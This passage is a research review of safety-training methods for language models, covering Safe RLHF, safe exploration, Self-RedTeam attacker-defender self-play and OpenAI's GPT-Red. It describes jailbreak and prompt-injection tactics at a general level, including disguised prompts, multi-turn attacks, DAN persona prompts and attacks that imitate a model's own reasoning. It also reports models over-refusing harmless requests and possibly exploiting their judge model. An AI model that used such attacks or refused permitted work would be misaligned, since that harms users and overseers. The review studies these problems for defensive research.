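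The three proved that, under their assumptions, both algorithms approach the best possible result within the harm limit, and they calculated how fast. Safe RLHF came with no such proof. Their theory also covers interactions of any length, whereas the Beaver models were trained only on single questions and answers. But they tested the algorithms on an artificial problem with 10 situations and 4 possible actions, using simulated judges, and left language models to future work. The proof guarantees only that average harm across all of training stays within the limit, so individual versions of the model may still exceed it.

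Asking people at every step would also add expense, which reward models are meant to avoid. Safe RLHF already cost about $70,000 for annotation and $120,000 for equipment. Each round took about two weeks of annotation and a week of quality control, compared with 10 to 20 hours of training.

### Safety during training

λ rises only after the model has broken the limit, so the model can be unsafe for part of its training. This matters if people read its answers during that time or if a developer releases an intermediate version. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that keeps the model within the limit at every step.

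The method adds the logarithm of the safety margin, the distance between the model and the limit, to the training objective. This creates a penalty that grows without bound as the margin approaches zero. Training also uses a cautious estimate of the margin and limits each step to using up at most half of what remains. Under the method's assumptions, this keeps every version of the model within the limit with high probability, including the slightly altered versions that training creates to gather feedback. The starting model must already be within the limit.

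Chen and colleagues compared this algorithm with an older one by Liu, Kline and Wei on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. With the older algorithm, 43.5% of the versions produced during training broke the limit, compared with none with the new one. Because the new algorithm was more cautious, the model gained less helpfulness, rising from 2.39 to 2.74 rather than the 2.94 it reached with the older algorithm.

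Unlike ordinary training, the experiment adjusted only eight parameters. The Beaver reward and cost models stood in for human judges, so any errors in those models affected the results. Each step used about 524,000 simulated judgements, or some 157 million over 300 steps, which is about 150 times the number of labels and comparisons in BeaverTails-330k. The limit still applies to an average, so every version of the model can meet it while some of its answers are harmful.

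## Can a model become safer by attacking itself?

Safe RLHF relied on researchers to find new attacks by hand between rounds of training. In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender, so it finds the attacks itself and can learn from a successful one immediately. The method applies the self-play from Liu's earlier multi-agent research to safety. Liu and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

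### How the game works

Training uses 26,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Half ask for something harmful. The other half resemble harmful requests but are innocent, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. A round has four steps:

1. The model acts as the attacker and rewrites a prompt. It disguises the purpose of a harmful prompt, or makes a harmless one look suspicious without making it harmful.
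2. The same model, under different instructions, acts as the defender and answers the rewritten prompt.
3. A judge model called WildGuard decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm turns these labels into rewards for both roles and updates the model.

Half of the prompts skip the first step, so the defender also trains on plain requests. In each role the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and that reasoning stays hidden from the other role.

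The defender's reward has one part for harm and one for refusal. With both weights set to 1, the totals are:

| Prompt | Answer | Harm | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless, and not a refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
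| Harmless | Harmful | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The attacker receives the same total with the opposite sign, so this part of the game is zero-sum. The refusal reward discourages the defender from refusing everything, because the defender loses two points whenever it refuses a harmless request.

With equal weights, however, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt scores 0, the same as a refusal, so the reward doesn't favor the refusal. Weighting harm more heavily would fix this. If harm counted for 2 and refusal for 1, the refusal would score +1 and the harmful answer −1. Liu and colleagues don't report the weights they used.

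Both roles also earn a small reward for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer. The attacker earns another if the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the original, which stops the attacker from turning harmless prompts into harmful ones. The algorithm compares each role's rewards only with other rewards for that role. Liu and colleagues found this critical for training a single model on opposite rewards.

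### Why a defender at equilibrium would be safe

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified version of the game. Let $y_A$ be the attacker's prompt, $y_D$ the defender's answer and $r$ the defender's reward. The attacker's strategy $\pi_A$ and the defender's strategy $\pi_D$ pull the average reward in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}[r(y_A, y_D)]$$

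An unsafe answer scores −1, and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. The theorem holds that if the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the defender at equilibrium gives an unsafe answer to some prompt.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. At equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so the defender's average must already be −1.
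3. A defender that refused everything would average at least 0. The defender could therefore gain by switching, which is impossible at equilibrium.

The third step depends on the assumption that a refusal never scores below zero. The rewards in the table meet all the theorem's requirements only if harm has more weight than refusal. If refusal has more weight, refusing a harmless prompt scores below zero. If the weights are equal, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt isn't penalised.

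The proof also treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why this matters. Let $V$ be the defender's average reward at equilibrium. Take a prompt that the attacker never uses, and suppose the defender answers it unsafely with probability $p$ and otherwise earns the top reward of 1. Its average on that prompt is

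$$-p + (1 - p) = 1 - 2p$$

The attacker has no reason to switch to this prompt as long as $1 - 2p$ is at least $V$, so $p$ can be as high as $(1 - V)/2$. If $V$ is 0, the defender could answer unsafely half the time, because its excellent answers would offset the dangerous ones. Safe RLHF's limit on average cost has a similar weakness. The problem disappears for prompts on which no safe answer scores above zero, because nothing can then offset an unsafe answer.

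*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give the best possible answer to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. If a refusal scores at least zero, the defender never gives an answer that scores below zero, because refusing would score higher. Wen and colleagues point out that this guarantee is stronger than Self-RedTeam's. It also assumes more, because a defender that is optimal on every prompt is much harder to achieve. They acknowledge that finding the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, so they approximate it by training two separate models in turn.

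*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the attacker and defender separate objectives rather than exactly opposite ones. This game has a single equilibrium in an idealised setting where a model can adjust its answer to each prompt independently.

None of this shows that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues state in an appendix that their theorem describes a property of the equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training converges to it. Jaques likewise said in the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* that the game was "at least pointing us in the right direction to a provably safe model".

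### What training achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five models and compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. They also tested both methods with extra training on ordinary answers from the original model, to preserve its conversational ability. Self-RedTeam is self-play with this extra training.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B. Attack success is the share of disguised harmful prompts that led to a harmful answer. Compliance is the share of suspicious-looking but harmless prompts that the model answered. The win rate is how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's, corrected for length.

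| Version | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Compliance | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.9% | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.91% |
| Fixed attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.51% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 95.5% | 20.99% |
| Fixed attacks, extra examples | 12.2% | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.50% |
| Self-play, extra examples (Self-RedTeam) | 8.0% | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.09% |
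| Self-play, no private reasoning or extra examples | 4.7% | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.73% |

Self-play protected the model against these attacks better than training on fixed ones, but it also led to more refusals of harmless prompts. The extra examples restored the win rate but reduced safety somewhat. Private reasoning brought this model little benefit, since the version without it was safer than Self-RedTeam on both tests and had nearly the same win rate. It mattered much more for Llama-3.1-8B, whose compliance fell from 98.4% to 93.6% under Self-RedTeam but to 52.8% without private reasoning.

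For all four models that had kept their original safety training, Self-RedTeam with the extra examples did better on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak than training against fixed attacks. Its lead was largest on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training prompts, though from a different part of the collection. On DAN, a set of prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona without rules, training against fixed attacks did slightly better for all four.

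Llama-3.1-8B's win rate also fell, from 24.74% to 21.41%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions about things like length, the four models lost between 5.9 and 8.5 percentage points. Training on fixed attacks led to similar losses, so self-play may not be the cause. The fifth model, a Llama with its safety training removed, became much safer, but its compliance fell from 99.2% to 80.6%.

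Jaques ended the talk by calling the procedure "95% safer than RLHF". That figure fits one of the best results, in which the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 6.3% to 0.3% on plain harmful prompts in WildGuardTest. Across all nine tests of harmful prompts, the four models each improved by an average of between 33.4% and 45.2%.

Attacks that adapt to the model remained a serious problem after Self-RedTeam training. X-Teaming, which uses GPT-4o to plan a harmful request spread over several turns of conversation, succeeded 76% to 88% of the time against the three Qwen models before training and 62% to 80% afterwards. The test covered only 50 harmful behaviours, so the ten-point drop for Qwen2.5-14B is about five behaviours. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, which may explain why it helped less against X-Teaming than against PAIR, a method that repeatedly refines one prompt.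 PAIR's success rate against Qwen2.5-14B fell from 21.8% to 10.8%.

Liu and colleagues also compared Self-RedTeam with two existing defences, LLM-LAT and CircuitBreaker. LLM-LAT made Llama-3.1-8B very hard to attack, but the model then answered only 0.4% of the harmless prompts in an over-refusal test, compared with 94.8% under Self-RedTeam. CircuitBreaker had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B, but on Llama it beat Self-RedTeam on DAN, with an attack success rate of 5.0% versus 21.3%, and kept a higher win rate.

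### Does self-play find more kinds of attack?

An attacker trained against a fixed defender can keep using any attack that works. In self-play, the defender learns to resist that attack, so the attacker has to find another. To test this, Liu and colleagues compared attacks from self-play with those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those from the attacker trained alone, as measured by similarity in meaning. GPT-4o also sorted about 250 attacks from each method into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained alone wrapped the request in a detailed story 86.3% of the time, while the most common tactic in self-play made up 29.8% of attacks. Accounting for how evenly the attacks were spread, self-play was equivalent to using 4.6 tactics equally often, compared with 1.9 for the attacker trained alone.

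Much of the difference seems to come from self-play preventing a loss of variety, since its attacks were only about 4% more diverse than those of an untrained model. Liu and colleagues also argue that the attacks are novel because their wording is harder for the original model to predict, with a score of 24.74 against 8.62. But unpredictable wording doesn't make an attack effective, and the paper is inconsistent about the lower score, which belongs to the attacker trained alone in the main text and to the untrained model in the appendix.

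### Did the model just learn to please the judge?

WildGuard supplied the training rewards and also scored many of the tests, so the model might have learned to exploit WildGuard's mistakes. Liu and colleagues give three replies. First, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and still used WildGuard for testing. This model did better on 8 of 11 measures than the one trained with WildGuard. Second, Self-RedTeam also reduced the success of adaptive attacks, which other models judged. Third, Self-RedTeam improved results on benchmarks whose prompts have predefined labels.

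The first two replies are good evidence that the gains don't depend on one judge's quirks, although different judges may make some of the same mistakes. The third reply is weaker, because a label shows only whether a prompt is harmful, and a classifier may still be needed to determine whether the answer refuses it. Llama-3.1-8B's score on one of these benchmarks, StrongREJECT, fell from 97.1% to 95.8%, although Liu and colleagues claim that results improved on all of them.

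### Can one model be its own opponent?

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, make two objections to Self-RedTeam. One is that a defender that always refuses can be part of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose every refusal scores zero, and the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer scores higher. The defender can't do better than refuse. The attacker can't gain by changing its prompts, because this defender would refuse those too and the score would still be zero. The theorem therefore guarantees that the defender is safe, but not that it is useful.

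This is correct for the simplified game in the theorem, but not for the rewards used in training. With those rewards, refusing a harmless prompt scores less than refusing a harmful one. If the defender always refused, the attacker would do best to send harmless prompts, and the defender would then gain by answering them. The attacker also can't choose only harmful prompts, because half of the prompts it receives are harmless and it is rewarded for keeping them harmless.

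In their appendix on the theorem's scope, Liu and colleagues treat the additional training rewards as limits on which strategies are allowed. One limit is that the defender can't refuse harmless requests. They say the theorem carries over unchanged, but its proof compares the defender with one that refuses everything, which this limit rules out. A simple repair is to compare the defender instead with one that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely. The proof then works if every harmless prompt has a safe answer that scores at least zero.

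The second objection is that the attacker and defender share one model. After a successful defence, training makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. After a successful attack, it does the reverse. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes interfere with each other because they affect the same parameters. The model then settles into "self-consistency", in which the attacker avoids prompts the defender can handle but doesn't discover stronger ones.

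Their argument shows that the two roles can interfere with each other, but not how strongly. The model receives different instructions in each role, so it can learn to behave differently in them. Liu and colleagues found some evidence of interference. When Llama-3.1-8B played the attacker, it refused to write 25.27% of the attacks, which they attribute to its safety training carrying over into that role. The three Qwen models refused at most 0.11%.

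*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured the conflict directly by comparing the updates the two roles would make to the same parameters. The average alignment was −0.00831, where a negative number means the updates oppose each other. With separate parameters for each role, it was −0.00008, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The conflict therefore seems real, but it is very small if the measure is the usual cosine similarity, on which −1 means exactly opposite.

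La Malfa and colleagues propose keeping the original model frozen and training two small add-ons, called adapters, one for each role. They compared this with Self-RedTeam on three Qwen models. These are the attack success rates on WildGuardTest's disguised prompts:

| Model | Original | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2% | 23.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.9% | 17.8% | 16.9% |
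| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.6% | 11.6% | 13.1% |

Separate adapters helped the smallest model a lot. On the largest model, Self-RedTeam was safer on five of the seven harmful-prompt tests, so sharing a model doesn't always weaken the defender.

The evidence about attackers supports the objection better. La Malfa and colleagues had attackers from both methods write 100 attacks on the original models. Self-RedTeam's attackers succeeded 18% of the time against the 3B model and 9% against the 7B model, compared with 35% and 24% for the separate adapters. The adapters' attacks were also much longer, so separation may not be the only reason they did better. Training the adapters was sometimes unstable and could leave a model producing strings of exclamation marks.

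Liu and colleagues chose a single model partly because a second would roughly double the memory needed. They also wanted the model to find its own blind spots instead of adapting to an outside attacker. Other researchers have moved towards separate roles, as in MAGIC. According to La Malfa and colleagues, another 2026 method, TriPlay-RL, adds an evaluator as a third role to make training more stable.

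### Self-play at a much larger scale

In July 2026, OpenAI described an attacker trained by self-play on a far larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) list the Self-RedTeam paper among the three works most similar to their own and say that they "dramatically scale" its approach. They also cite it as a precedent for training on conversations that an attacker steers towards forbidden content, but they don't say that it inspired GPT-Red.

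GPT-Red mainly attacks through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. It starts from GPT-5.5 and trains against a varied group of separate defenders. Before submitting an attack, it can test and revise it on the defender. The attacker earns a reward if its attack works and follows the rules, while the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models, whereas Self-RedTeam's experiments typically took two to four hours on four graphics processors.

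Some of Wallace and colleagues' findings agree with those of Liu and colleagues. Attackers trained alone tended to repeat themselves and did worse against unfamiliar defenders, and defenders trained by self-play became more robust than those trained against frozen attackers. But Wallace and colleagues also found that self-play with only one defender often led the attacker to settle on a narrow set of tactics. Adding more defenders gave the attacker an incentive to look for each one's weaknesses. Self-play with a single defender may therefore not be enough to keep attacks varied, even though that defender keeps changing.

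OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One of the strongest attacks imitates a model's own reasoning so that the model mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own thoughts. GPT-5.1 resisted such attacks 5.2% of the time, and GPT-5.6 95.9% of the time. On kinds of attack and tasks kept out of training, GPT-5.6's success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. GPT-Red has had less training on persuading models to produce forbidden content, the kind of attack Self-RedTeam addresses, so these results are weak evidence of how well self-play at this scale would work against such attacks.
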